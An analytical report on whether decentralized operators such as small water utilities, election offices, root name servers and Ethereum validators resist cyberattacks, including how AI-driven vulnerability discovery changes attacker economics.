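In 2024 the EPA also warned that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected were breaking a 2018 law that requires risk assessments and emergency plans. The law exempts the smallest systems, those that serve 3,300 people or fewer.

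State governments may not be able to fill the gap. *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026) covers a September report by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers and the contractor GDIT. State officials said they need more money, staff and federal support to protect water, energy and healthcare. The officials would receive any extra money and GDIT sells technology services to governments, so neither is a neutral judge of how much is needed. But the federal government had also cut its cybersecurity workforce, which left states with less help.

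The July attacks don't prove that small utilities fail more often than large ones. CISA (2026) warned that attackers were targeting water organizations of all sizes. It said even those with mature security should check their connections, because employees or contractors may have installed cellular modems that appear in no record. The defenses against this attack cost almost nothing, but a utility has to know that a controller is exposed before it can set a password or turn the switch that blocks remote changes to the controller's program.

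Someone also has to read the warnings and have time to act on them. The federal agencies first published their advisory on April 7 and updated it on Wednesday, July 22. A town that learned of the danger only from the update had two working days left before the attacks began that Sunday. Rockwell had been telling customers since at least 2018 not to connect controllers directly to the Internet.

The advice has worked, but slowly. According to Forescout, the number of exposed Rockwell controllers worldwide fell from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026, a drop of 47% in six years. On August 3, a week after the Minnesota attacks, the number was 4,407. One central administrator could have disconnected its controllers much faster if it knew where they were.

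### Why does a patch cost a small town more?

No patch would have prevented the July attacks if, as it appears, the attackers used no software flaw. Many other attacks do use one, and then a small operator has to do nearly as much work as a large one to protect far fewer people. To patch a controller, an operator has to:

1. Learn about the flaw and find out which of its controllers have it.
2. Decide whether an attacker could reach those controllers and how urgent the repair is.
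3. Get a fix that the manufacturer has approved for that equipment.
4. Save a copy of the current program and test the fix, ideally on a spare controller.
5. Stop the equipment or run it by hand while installing the fix.
6. Check that everything works, and restore the old version if it doesn't.

Patching a controller can take a long time. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer has to certify a fix, that the plant may have to go offline, and that sometimes no fix exists. Rockwell discontinued the MicroLogix 1100 controller in 2022, so its owners can't expect more patches and have to replace it or isolate it from the Internet. A small town may also have no spare controller, so it would have to test the fix on the one that runs its water pumps.

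Suppose researching, planning and testing an update takes 12 hours for each model of controller, and installing it takes one more hour per controller. The table compares a town of 1,700 people with four controllers, a city of 80,000 with 16, and a shared provider that serves 47 towns like the first, with a total population of about 80,000.

| Who does the work | Total hours | Hours per 1,000 residents |
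|---|---|---|
| One small town | 16 | 9.4 |
| One city | 28 | 0.35 |
| Shared provider, same model in all 47 towns | 200 | 2.5 |
| Shared provider, two models | 212 | 2.7 |
| Shared provider, a different model in every town | 752 | 9.4 |

The small town spends 27 times as many hours per resident as the city. A shared provider removes most of the difference only if the towns have the same equipment. If every town has a different model, the provider has to repeat the research and testing 47 times and saves nothing.

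But supporting two models instead of one adds only 12 hours and halves the number of towns that a flaw in one model can affect. The calculation leaves out training and spare parts for the second model, which would add to the total. Still, a region can divide its towns between two models instead of using identical equipment everywhere or a different product in every town.

### Four times as many vulnerabilities

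The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps state and local governments with cybersecurity, counted 4,274 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026. It cautions that about 90% are not practically exploitable, which leaves roughly 1,700 from October 2026 that attackers might use. To find those, someone has to sort the whole list. At two minutes per vulnerability, that would take 569 hours, more than three full-time employees could manage in a month. One employee could have sorted the October 2025 list in that time.

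A town doesn't need to read the whole list, because it uses only a few of the products. If 0.5% of the vulnerabilities concern its software and equipment, it has about 85 to consider in a month instead of 21. If the 90% figure applies to those too, eight or nine need attention. At 16 hours each, as in the example above, they would take most of one employee's time that month, in a town that may have only two employees. Most updates are much quicker because office computers can often install them automatically, but a controller that runs a pump usually can't.

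Much of the increase probably comes from people using AI to search for flaws, most of which existed before anyone disclosed them, so the higher count doesn't mean that software has become four times as dangerous. An operator that installs the fixes promptly ends up with safer systems, but one that can't keep up may be worse off, because attackers also learn from disclosures where to look. The rise in disclosures may therefore widen the gap between large and small operators even if the software is improving.

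### Are small, simple systems safer?

Small towns are exposed to attackers who search the Internet for any controller they can reach, though they may be of little interest to spies looking for valuable secrets or criminals hoping for a large ransom. Braham's mayor, Nate George, told McLaughlin that the attackers were targeting vulnerable technology rather than Braham in particular. CSIS likewise describes the attacks as opportunistic. This fits the German finding that ransomware struck local governments regardless of size.

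Many small towns may not know that they were attacked, so the small number of known victims doesn't show that attackers leave them alone. According to cyberwarrior76, one Georgia utility took seven days to recognize a pump failure as a possible attack, and another learned of its intrusion from a federal agency. A small town that finds a pump stopped may restart it and never ask why. Estimates of how often small operators fail that count only confirmed attacks will therefore be too low.

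A stronger argument is that small systems are simpler. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he keeps remote access out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. Attackers can't reach a controller over the Internet if it isn't connected. Braham also disconnected its treatment plant after the attack, according to the University of Minnesota's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*. Forescout says smaller systems in Minnesota could still fall back on manual control, while more automated ones might not be able to.

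However, keeping one person on duty around the clock for manual operation takes 168 hours a week, the work of more than four full-time employees, and Cavendish has two operators. Braham needed manual control only briefly, but CISA reported that other utilities needed it for longer. A small staff could struggle to run a system manually for a week, especially if they also had to deal with a storm or a broken main.

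A utility that disconnects its modems also loses the convenience it installed them for. If each visit takes half an hour, checking four sites takes two hours a day and checking 16 takes eight. A town with four sites may find daily visits easier than securing a remote connection, as long as it can tolerate faults going unnoticed until the next visit.

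## Does AI help attackers overcome differences between systems?

A town that uses an unusual product has had some protection because few criminals would bother to attack it. Preparing an attack takes skilled work, which an attacker does once per product and can then reuse against every customer. If a product has few customers, the attack may never bring in enough to justify that work. AI could remove this protection by making attacks much easier to prepare.

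Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that Internet users can't all face a determined attacker who will try everything against them, although security advice often assumes such an attacker. Two billion users would outnumber even two million criminals by a thousand to one. Criminals who want money also need their average gain to exceed their costs, which include failed attempts, the search for victims and the difficulty of turning access into cash.

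An invented example shows how this protects rare products. An attack succeeds against 10% of targets and earns $5,000 each time, or $500 per target on average. A product with 1,000 users therefore yields $500,000, and one with 100 users yields $50,000. If it costs $200,000 to prepare an attack on a product, only the larger one is worth attacking. Dividing the 1,000 users equally among ten products would therefore protect all of the roughly 100 people who would otherwise be victims.

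If attacking each product costs $20,000, all ten are worth attacking. The attacker earns $300,000 after costs, compared with $480,000 if everyone had used the same product. Variety still reduces the attacker's profit, but it doesn't reduce the number of victims. All ten products become worth attacking together, when the cost per product falls below $50,000.

A product has to be rare everywhere, not just in one region, to deter attackers this way. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, note that criminals who attack on a large scale mostly get their tools from a shared pool rather than building their own. If 100 towns split between two products that each have millions of users elsewhere, both products remain worth attacking. The split doesn't deter attackers, though the towns may still benefit if only one of the products fails.

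### The cost of each extra target

Attackers may also have to do some work for each victim. Herley distinguishes attacks that cost little more when the number of targets doubles, such as worms, from attacks whose cost rises in proportion to the number of targets, such as deceptions based on research into each victim. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a pet's name. The name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

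Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attackers who work on victims one at a time need victims with far more to steal than average and a way to recognize them. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker breaks even at 20 attempts per success, the attacker needs a clue that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest.

The table adds a cost per target to the invented example and shows how many users a product needs before an attack on it breaks even.

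| | $400 of work per target | $50 of work per target |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation costs $200,000 | 2,000 users | 445 users |
| Preparation costs $20,000 | 200 users | 45 users |

A product with 100 users becomes a target only if it takes less work both to study the product and to attack each user. AI could reduce both kinds of work, since a program that can study unfamiliar software can also research a million individual targets. Customers of the same product have different settings and firewalls, which add to the work per target, so separate administration could deter attackers even if everyone used that product.

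These calculations don't apply to spies or hostile governments, which may spend far more on an attack than it could ever earn.

### How attackers behaved before AI

Allodi and colleagues tested the idea that attackers avoid unnecessary work. In their model, an attacker who has prepared one attack gradually runs out of victims as owners repair their machines:

machines still open to the attack after time t = N × θ × e^(−λt)

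N is the number of machines, θ is the share initially vulnerable to the attack, and λ is the rate at which owners repair them. If owners repair 90% within six months, the number still vulnerable halves about every eight weeks. The attacker pays for a new attack only when the old one no longer earns enough. A second attack on the same version of a program would mostly reach the same machines, so the model predicts that attackers will usually use only one attack per version.

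The predictions mostly held in about two million records of attacks from the security company Symantec. When a computer was attacked twice, 1,000 days apart, the second attack still used the same flaw in about 20% of cases. The results for server software were less clear. The main exception to the predictions was an old version of Internet Explorer, for which attackers used two flaws. The code for one attack was largely a rearranged copy of the code for the other, so the second attack took almost no work to prepare.

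That exception suggests that cheap AI tools might let attackers exploit more flaws. Allodi and colleagues point out that as the cost of preparation approaches zero, their model again allows for an all-powerful attacker who can exploit any flaw at any time. They also acknowledge another possible explanation for the pattern in their data, collected in 2013, which is that only a few people had the skill to write such attacks. AI could also give more people that ability.

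### Has AI cut the cost?

The best evidence that AI makes flaws easier to find comes from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found them in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public at first. In April 2026 the company gave access to selected organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

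Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first month of this effort. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

The number of different programs a model can examine matters more to the value of variety than the number of flaws it finds. Anthropic also used the model to examine more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 serious flaws. By May 22, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. A human expert on one operating system may need months to learn another, but this one model worked on more than a thousand programs.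 If attackers can do the same, dividing users among ten products no longer multiplies the attackers' preparation work by ten.

Anthropic says such models greatly reduce the time and cost of an attack, but gives no figure for the cost. After finding a flaw, a criminal still has to build a working attack, choose victims and make money from them. The model could sometimes build the attack, and did so for a widely used encryption library, whose developers have since fixed the flaw. The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that Anthropic benefits commercially from calling its model too dangerous to release, and that the 90.6% may not hold for the flaws nobody has checked.

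By autumn, vendors were fixing flaws at an unusual rate. On November 3, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said Linux kernel developers alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

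Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine cheap AI models with software that security testers built to check their own defenses. These tools work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run on many targets. But the NCSC said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

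This suggests that by November AI had mainly reduced the effort needed per target, not the effort needed to prepare for an unfamiliar product. In the table above, that is a move from the left column to the right. This change weakens the protection that towns get from different settings and habits, because a tool that tries every entry point at all 100 towns will find the one with a forgotten password. The change does less to expose towns whose software is unusual and well maintained.

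Attacks may also be getting easier to prepare. When the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on December 1, two AI models had already solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built for testing, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Nobody had planted a flaw in that network. The test shows what the models can do, but not how criminals are using them.

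The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning from December 5, says attackers have used AI since at least October to automate several stages of a break-in, from studying targets to copying their data. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) The targets were in several critical sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named no victims or culprits, though CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. Without knowing which products the victims used, we can't tell whether AI helped the attackers get into unusual systems or only into more of the common ones.

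### Will defenders find the flaws first?

AI may eventually help defenders more, if software contains a limited number of flaws and defenders remove them faster than attackers can use them. MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos* cites Geer's question of whether we can count the flaws in software as we might count frogs in a pond. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that experts had examined closely. MTS argues that if flaws were endless, the model would have found a thousand. Finding one suggests that each repair makes the next flaw harder to find, and that defenders gain a lasting advantage from starting early.

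Even so, as AI gets better at finding flaws, the number that attackers can use could rise before it falls. For example, a program might have 100 flaws, with attackers and defenders searching independently and finding the same share. If defenders repair everything they find, attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and the defenders have missed. That leaves attackers about five flaws if each side finds 5%, 25 if each finds 50%, and one if each finds 99%. If both sides search with the same AI model, they tend to find the same flaws, so the shared model helps defenders by leaving attackers fewer flaws to use at every stage.

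Repairs take time. By May 22, developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many more repairs were probably on the way, since developers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some volunteers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Operators then have to install each repair, which is hardest for those with the fewest staff. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

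Rarely used products may be the last to benefit. Anthropic's Project Glasswing started with some of the world's largest software companies, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it added about 150 organizations in June. *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that the greater danger lies with thousands of smaller makers whose code no outsider has reviewed. Secrecy used to give them some protection, but AI can now look for flaws in a program without its source code. The article adds that over 40% of the flaws attackers exploited in 2025 involved products their makers no longer supported. Finding more flaws in those products helps their owners only if they can replace or isolate the products.

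A maker pays for a careful search for flaws once per product, just as an attacker pays once per product to develop an attack. A $20,000 search costs $20 per user for a product with 1,000 users and $200 per user for one with 100. The maker of the smaller product may decide not to pay, especially if its customers would bear the losses from an attack. Suppose that each product has 100 flaws and attackers find half of them. If the larger product's maker has repaired 90% of its flaws and the smaller product's maker has never looked for any, attackers can use about five of the flaws they found in the larger product and all 50 in the smaller one.

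A town with a rare product is safer only as long as attackers leave that product alone. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (*When will my PLC support Mirai?*, 2020) tracked more than 10,000 industrial devices on the Internet. They looked to attackers' costs and rewards to explain why the mass attacks that researchers had predicted for nearly a decade had not come, even though the number of vulnerable devices kept growing. The attacks on water utilities in July 2026 were much closer to those predictions. Those attackers may not have wanted money, so protection that depends on attackers' motives can end even if their costs stay the same.

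### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two serious flaws, which *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) lists among those that AI discovered. An attacker could use them to run programs on a web server without logging in, and might then steal data or change the site (Malwarebytes, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). The websites had many separate owners and administrators but all depended on the same component.

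*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers made the first known attempts to exploit PHP2Shell on October 17, four days before the patches were released. Large-scale attempts began soon after the release on October 21. Administrators around the world hurried to install the patches, and many took their sites offline while they did. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the developers patched four versions of PHP, but Arghire notes that many servers run outdated ones. Their administrators had more work, since moving to a newer version can break a site that relies on the old one.

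*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there had been millions of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws by October 22, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked. Germany's federal cybersecurity office said the flaws were harder to exploit than it had expected. Differences between servers may have been one reason, but the flaws could also have been hard to exploit on any server.

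*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on October 28 that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government, after attempts on targets in four countries. Operators could be exposed through their security equipment as well as their websites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the overall situation in late October.

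For many organizations, the precautions probably caused more disruption than the attackers did. Banks in Japan went offline, for example. A shared flaw can thus make separate operators stop work at the same time even if nobody breaks in. Each operator could still decide for itself whether to close. A town might close its museum's website for a day but keep its benefits system running. The roughly 30% of websites that don't use PHP had no reason to close.

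Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle this, because there might have been many more if administrators had waited. The case also shows an advantage of popular software. PHP's popularity made an attack worth almost any effort to prepare, but it also attracted people who searched for flaws, watched for attacks and spread the news of a fix. If a program used by only 100 towns had a similar flaw, its maker might learn of it only after an attack.

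### What variety still provides

If attacks become cheap, variety may no longer deter criminals, but it can still delay them. Suppose a team prepares attacks on ten products one at a time, taking 30 days for each. The tenth attack is ready 270 days after the first. An AI tool that needs three days per product shortens this to 27 days. Infosecurity Magazine gives 30 days as the typical time to patch firewalls and similar equipment, so even operators of the tenth product might patch too late. An attacker who can afford to run ten copies of the tool at once can have all ten attacks ready at the same time. The delay therefore protects operators less as AI gets cheaper, unless they also respond faster.

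The benefit of warning may last longer, because an attacker who needs ten different attacks has more chances to be noticed. If defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each attack in time to warn others, they have an 89% chance of noticing at least one of ten. Herley similarly argues that mass attacks are so visible that they alert both defenders and rival criminals. The NCSC says current AI tools are easy to detect, but warns that later ones may not be. If the chance of noticing each attack fell to 2%, the chance of noticing at least one would fall to 18%.

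A warning also has to be useful to the operators who receive it. A warning that attackers are looking for forgotten passwords helps every town, whatever systems it runs, but a warning about a flaw in one product helps towns that use another only by alerting them that attackers are active. This favors variety for now, because the attacks that the NCSC described relied on familiar weaknesses that any town can check for.

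Partial survival, where some towns keep working while others are down, doesn't depend on attacks being expensive. The earlier calculation for towns divided among k products, which assumed independent attacks and the square rule for harm, used a 2% yearly chance that an attack on a given product succeeds. If that chance is p, using k products instead of one removes this share of the expected harm:

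(1 − 1/k) × (1 − p)

With ten products, the share is 88% if p is 2%, 72% if p is 20% and 18% if p is 80%. Variety would therefore keep most of its value even if AI made successful attacks ten times as common. The harm it prevents would rise from 176 to 1,440 units a year, because there would be much more harm to prevent.

This depends heavily on the products failing independently. A new AI model could make every product easier to attack in the same month. If the 20% came from one year in five in which attackers got into all ten products, ten products would be no better than one. Anthropic's results make this a serious possibility, since one model found flaws in a thousand different programs. But attackers would also need working attacks on all ten products before any maker repaired its own, and makers work at different speeds.

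Some differences between systems can protect them regardless of what attackers know. For example, if some towns keep their pump controllers completely offline, those pumps can keep running even when attackers know how to compromise every brand of controller.

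## How have networks of independent operators fared in practice?

US elections, the Internet's root name servers and the Ethereum blockchain have all run for years without a central operator. In each, separate organizations or individuals do the same job under common rules. All three have had failures that most users barely noticed or that officials could repair afterwards.

| | US elections | Root name servers | Ethereum |
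|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | About 10,000 local offices | 12 organizations | Many companies and individuals |
| How much the technology differs | Few equipment makers, but varied procedures | Several programs, on many networks | Several programs, one of which more than half the network may use |
| What went wrong | A late update stopped ballot scanners in November 2026 | Floods of traffic in 2002 and 2015 | A fault in the Prysm program in December 2025 |
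| How far it spread | Nearly all of one county | Most of the 13 server addresses, with little effect on users | Up to a quarter of the network, for about four and a half hours |

### Thousands of election offices

Local officials run American elections under state law. *Election Administration in 2026* (Patrick, 2026) reports that Arizona has 15 local offices, one for each county, while Michigan and Wisconsin have hundreds because cities and townships do the work. The 8% of offices in large urban centers serve 75% of the country's voters, while three-quarters of offices together serve 8%. About a third of offices have no full-time election administrator.

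By the earlier measure for operators of unequal size, 10,000 offices with this distribution are equivalent to at most about 1,400 offices of equal size, which is still far too many for an attacker to break into one by one. In Castro (2026), *How secure are the 2026 midterms?*, the political scientist Daniel Schatz calls decentralization an overlooked strength because it makes a single point of failure much harder to exploit.

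However, the offices buy from the same few companies. Three makers, Election Systems & Software, Hart InterCivic and Liberty Vote (formerly Dominion), have long supplied the equipment that about nine in ten American voters use. A flaw in one company's scanners could therefore exist in hundreds of otherwise unconnected offices.

In a close race, an attacker may need to compromise only one county. The Kansas secretary of state race in November 2026 was won by 5,600 votes, with 1.119 million people voting (Carpenter, 2026, *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals*). Moving 2,801 votes from the winner to the loser would have reversed the result. A contest that close is almost a weakest-link system, since the attacker can pick whichever large county has the poorest protection. The winner of the Texas Senate race won by about 1.19 million votes,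 so an attacker would have had to move nearly 600,000. Attackers also have to choose their targets before the count, when nobody knows for certain which contests will be close.

Small offices are the most likely to be poorly protected. Jeremy Epstein, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Castro that large jurisdictions are generally well prepared but that he worries about smaller ones with fewer resources.

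State and local election offices used to get more help from the federal government. In earlier federal elections, CISA ran a war room where it exchanged warnings with state and local officials. The day before the 2026 midterms, Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that the agency would be largely absent this time. ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026) reported that the administration had cut about 1,000 CISA employees, as well as $10 million from two cybersecurity programs, one of which helped election officials. Minnesota expected to pay private companies about $250,000 to test its systems for weaknesses. CISA published a security plan on September 24, which several officials said was too late. West Virginia's secretary of state disagreed in part, since CISA had continued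 to check his office's websites for free.

A state can hire a company to replace some of this, but it's harder to replace a body that hears from all 50 states and can tell one what has just happened in another. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, states and industry at a time when AI lets foreign governments produce deceptive messages more cheaply.

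### What went wrong in November 2026

Election Day, November 3, was mostly routine. *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) describes the problems as sporadic and typical, with causes including bad weather and administrative mistakes.

The clearest technical failure was in Westchester County, north of New York City. *Programming update led to Westchester election machine problems; county executive ‘furious’* (Katz, 2026) reports that scanners in all but one of the county's municipalities did not accept ballots. KSL's *Election Day unfolds with relatively few problems including weather, machine issues* attributes the fault to a program update made after officials had prepared and tested the equipment. Voters could still mark paper ballots, which poll workers stored in emergency bags.

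Staff from both parties had scanned 79,447 emergency ballots in Westchester County by November 6 (News 12 Westchester, *Westchester County scans 79,447 emergency ballots as counting continues after Election Day*, 2026) and finished four days later (Westchester County, *Board of Elections*, 2026). The incumbent in a closely watched House race that included part of the county conceded before the final count (CBS News, *Rep. Mike Lawler calls Cait Conley to concede N.Y.-17 race*, 2026).

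Nearly all of Westchester's scanners failed together, but there is no sign that the problem occurred outside the county. If one national office had programmed every scanner in the country, the same late change might have delayed the count everywhere.

Other faults were smaller. A new safety feature malfunctioned in Broward County, Florida, and delayed voting by 20 minutes. The county's election supervisor said some people left before they could vote.

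Rumors about the faults spread beyond the counties that had them. Equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote, according to *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Separate administration can keep a faulty update within one county, but people elsewhere may still lose confidence in the result.

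Known attacks on the midterms had little effect. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*, also mentions five spikes in traffic to a state's website for finding ballot drop boxes. By 9:30 that evening, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation. Before the election, the security company Check Point had seen threats against voters and election staff but none against voting systems or counts. Because no serious attack is known to have occurred, the midterms are weak evidence of how well decentralized elections would resist one.

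Local control of elections means that a federal administration has no single national election office to take over. *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had threatened to prosecute election officials, send agents to polling places and seize voting machines. The administration was also searching for noncitizen voters, but it insisted that no armed federal officers would guard the polls. By Tuesday afternoon, it had taken none of the steps Democrats feared most, according to KSL. KSL also reports that courts blocked most of the administration's legal efforts, which makes it hard to tell how much local control mattered in 2026.

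### How paper ballots expose a wrong count

Everyone could see that the Westchester scanners had failed. A scanner that accepts every ballot but counts some for the wrong candidate is more dangerous, and other scanners from the same maker might have the same flaw. Officials can find such an error by comparing the machines' totals with the paper ballots.

Walker (2026), in *Here’s how we know the election results will be accurate*, describes post-election audits as a way to double-check ballots for fraud or mistakes. Some audits recount a fixed sample. A risk-limiting audit keeps drawing ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. One common method works like this for a two-candidate race with a reported result of 56% to 44%:

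1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a paper ballot at random and read it by hand. Multiply the score by 1.12 (0.56 ÷ 0.5) if it is for the reported winner, or by 0.88 (0.44 ÷ 0.5) if it is for the loser.
3. Repeat until the score reaches 20, then approve the result. If the score stays too low, count every ballot by hand.

If the race had been a tie, the two multipliers would be equally likely and average 1, so the score would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported winner had actually lost, the chance would be even lower, so the audit approves a wrong winner at most 5% of the time.

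When the reported result is right, this takes about 420 ballots on average, whether the state has a million voters or ten million. A closer race needs many more, roughly 240,000 with the margin in the Kansas race for secretary of state. Officials can avoid most of that work if the scanners keep a record of each ballot that staff can match to the paper. Comparing the two would take about 1,240 ballots if no errors turned up.

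Sixteen states already use risk-limiting audits, and Texas began its first in November (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026). Colorado's audit found no discrepancies (Focal News, *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says*, 2026). In Georgia, staff counted over a million ballots by hand, and the results matched the reported ones 99.98% of the time (Focal News, *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, 2026). Audits in Kansas shifted fewer than 100 votes across three close statewide contests, less than 2% of the smallest margin.

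Audits of this kind greatly reduce the danger of relying on a few equipment makers. Even if every scanner in a state had the same flaw, the paper would still show the voters' choices. But officials have to guard the ballots between the vote and the audit, and an audit can't recover the votes of people who left without voting. Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026) attributes the smooth Election Day to paper ballots, preparation and professional staff. The group has long campaigned for paper ballots, but what happened in Westchester supports its point.

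### Thirteen addresses for the Internet's directory

When someone opens a website such as example.org, a computer at their Internet provider may first have to query the root name servers to find out which servers handle names ending in .org. It can store the answer for up to two days, so most visits to websites don't involve the root.

Twelve organizations run the root servers, which have 13 addresses because the company Verisign operates two. The others include NASA, the University of Maryland, a US Army laboratory, and organizations in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Each chooses its own equipment and network connections. They use several programs, including BIND, NSD and Knot, and some run more than one. Each address now leads to machines in several places, and the 13 together have well over a thousand sites.

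The operators all publish the same list, however. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages changes to it, and Verisign compiles and distributes it. A digital signature lets a provider's computer detect whether someone has altered a copy, but it doesn't reveal a mistake made before the list was signed, which could reach all 13 addresses.

On October 21, 2002, attackers flooded the root servers with traffic. Accounts of how many were affected differ:

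- Berger and Weil (2002), in *Net backbone withstands major attack*, cite a Verisign spokesman who said that attackers targeted all 13.
- Naraine (2002), in *Massive DDoS Attack Hit DNS Root Servers*, reports that the attack interrupted traffic on nine.
- Fisher (2002), in *Internet Survives Massive DDoS Attack*, reports that as many as seven went offline.

These numbers may all be right, because a server can receive a flood of traffic without slowing down, or slow down without going offline. The effect also depended on where the user was. *Nameserver DoS Attack October 2002*, by the Internet research center CAIDA, reports that 11 of the 13 servers responded more slowly to queries from San Diego. Some recovered within ten minutes, and others took about an hour. CAIDA judged the effect on users to be slight. An ICANN official said that no user had noticed, as far as the organization could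 tell.

Part of the reason is that a provider's computer can try another server when one doesn't answer. If nine of 13 servers don't answer and the computer tries them in random order, it needs 2.8 attempts on average to get a reply. That might add a few seconds, and only when the computer has no stored answer.

The network engineer Randy Bush thought the attack had received too much attention. In a message quoted on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2002), he complained that people shrugged when a large provider such as AT&T cut off many customers for hours, but treated an attack that users hardly noticed as a major disaster.

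The operators nevertheless strengthened the system by adding network connections and copies of the servers in more places, according to Gregory (2022), writing for IBM. Attackers tried again on November 30 and December 1, 2015, hitting ten of the 13 addresses with up to about five million queries a second each. Some servers stopped answering in some places, and addresses with only one or two sites generally did worst. Other services housed near the flooded servers also suffered. The operators said afterwards that they knew of no errors visible to users.

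Neither flood tested whether running different software protects the root servers, because a flood fills a server's network connection whatever program it runs. Spare capacity, many locations and stored answers limited the harm, and a single company could provide all of those. A serious flaw in BIND would be a better test of software diversity, because the operators that use NSD or Knot should be able to keep answering.

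### Why one third and two thirds matter on Ethereum

Ethereum is a public ledger that thousands of computers keep in agreement. Its validators deposit the network's currency, ether (ETH), for the right to add blocks of transactions and vote on them. One company can run thousands of validators. Every 12 seconds a validator gets a turn to add a block, and 32 turns make an epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes. Once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for a block, it becomes final, and users can rely on it staying in the ledger.

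Ethereum validators can choose among several programs, written by separate teams in different programming languages. The main ones include Prysm, Lighthouse, Teku and Nimbus. Because of the two-thirds rule, the consequences of a fault in one program depend on how many validators use it.

| Share of deposits that use the faulty program | If the program stops | If the program accepts an invalid block |
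|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | The rest can still make blocks final | The rest reject the block and carry on |
| Between one third and two thirds | New blocks stop becoming final | The ledger splits, and neither side can make blocks final |
| More than two thirds | New blocks stop becoming final, for longer | The faulty program's users can make an invalid ledger final |

A pause in finality is an inconvenience that Ethereum can repair automatically. It takes a growing share of the deposits of validators who aren't voting, until the voting validators hold two-thirds of what is left. If a program whose users held 40% of the deposits stopped, those users would have to lose a quarter of their deposits, leaving 30 alongside the other validators' 60. That would take about two weeks, and the program's developers would normally have fixed it long before then.

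An invalid final ledger is much worse. Validators who had voted for it could not simply switch to another ledger, because the rules punish contradictory votes. People would have to agree outside the system on which ledger to keep, and exchanges and other businesses might already have acted on the invalid one.

### The Prysm fault of December 2025

On December 4, 2025, a few hours after a major upgrade called Fusaka, nearly all computers running Prysm became overloaded. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, traces the overload to votes Prysm received from computers that had fallen out of step with the network. To check such a vote, Prysm reconstructed an earlier state of the ledger. Some computers tried to do this more than 700 times at once for the same point in the ledger, and no longer had the capacity to vote or add blocks on time.

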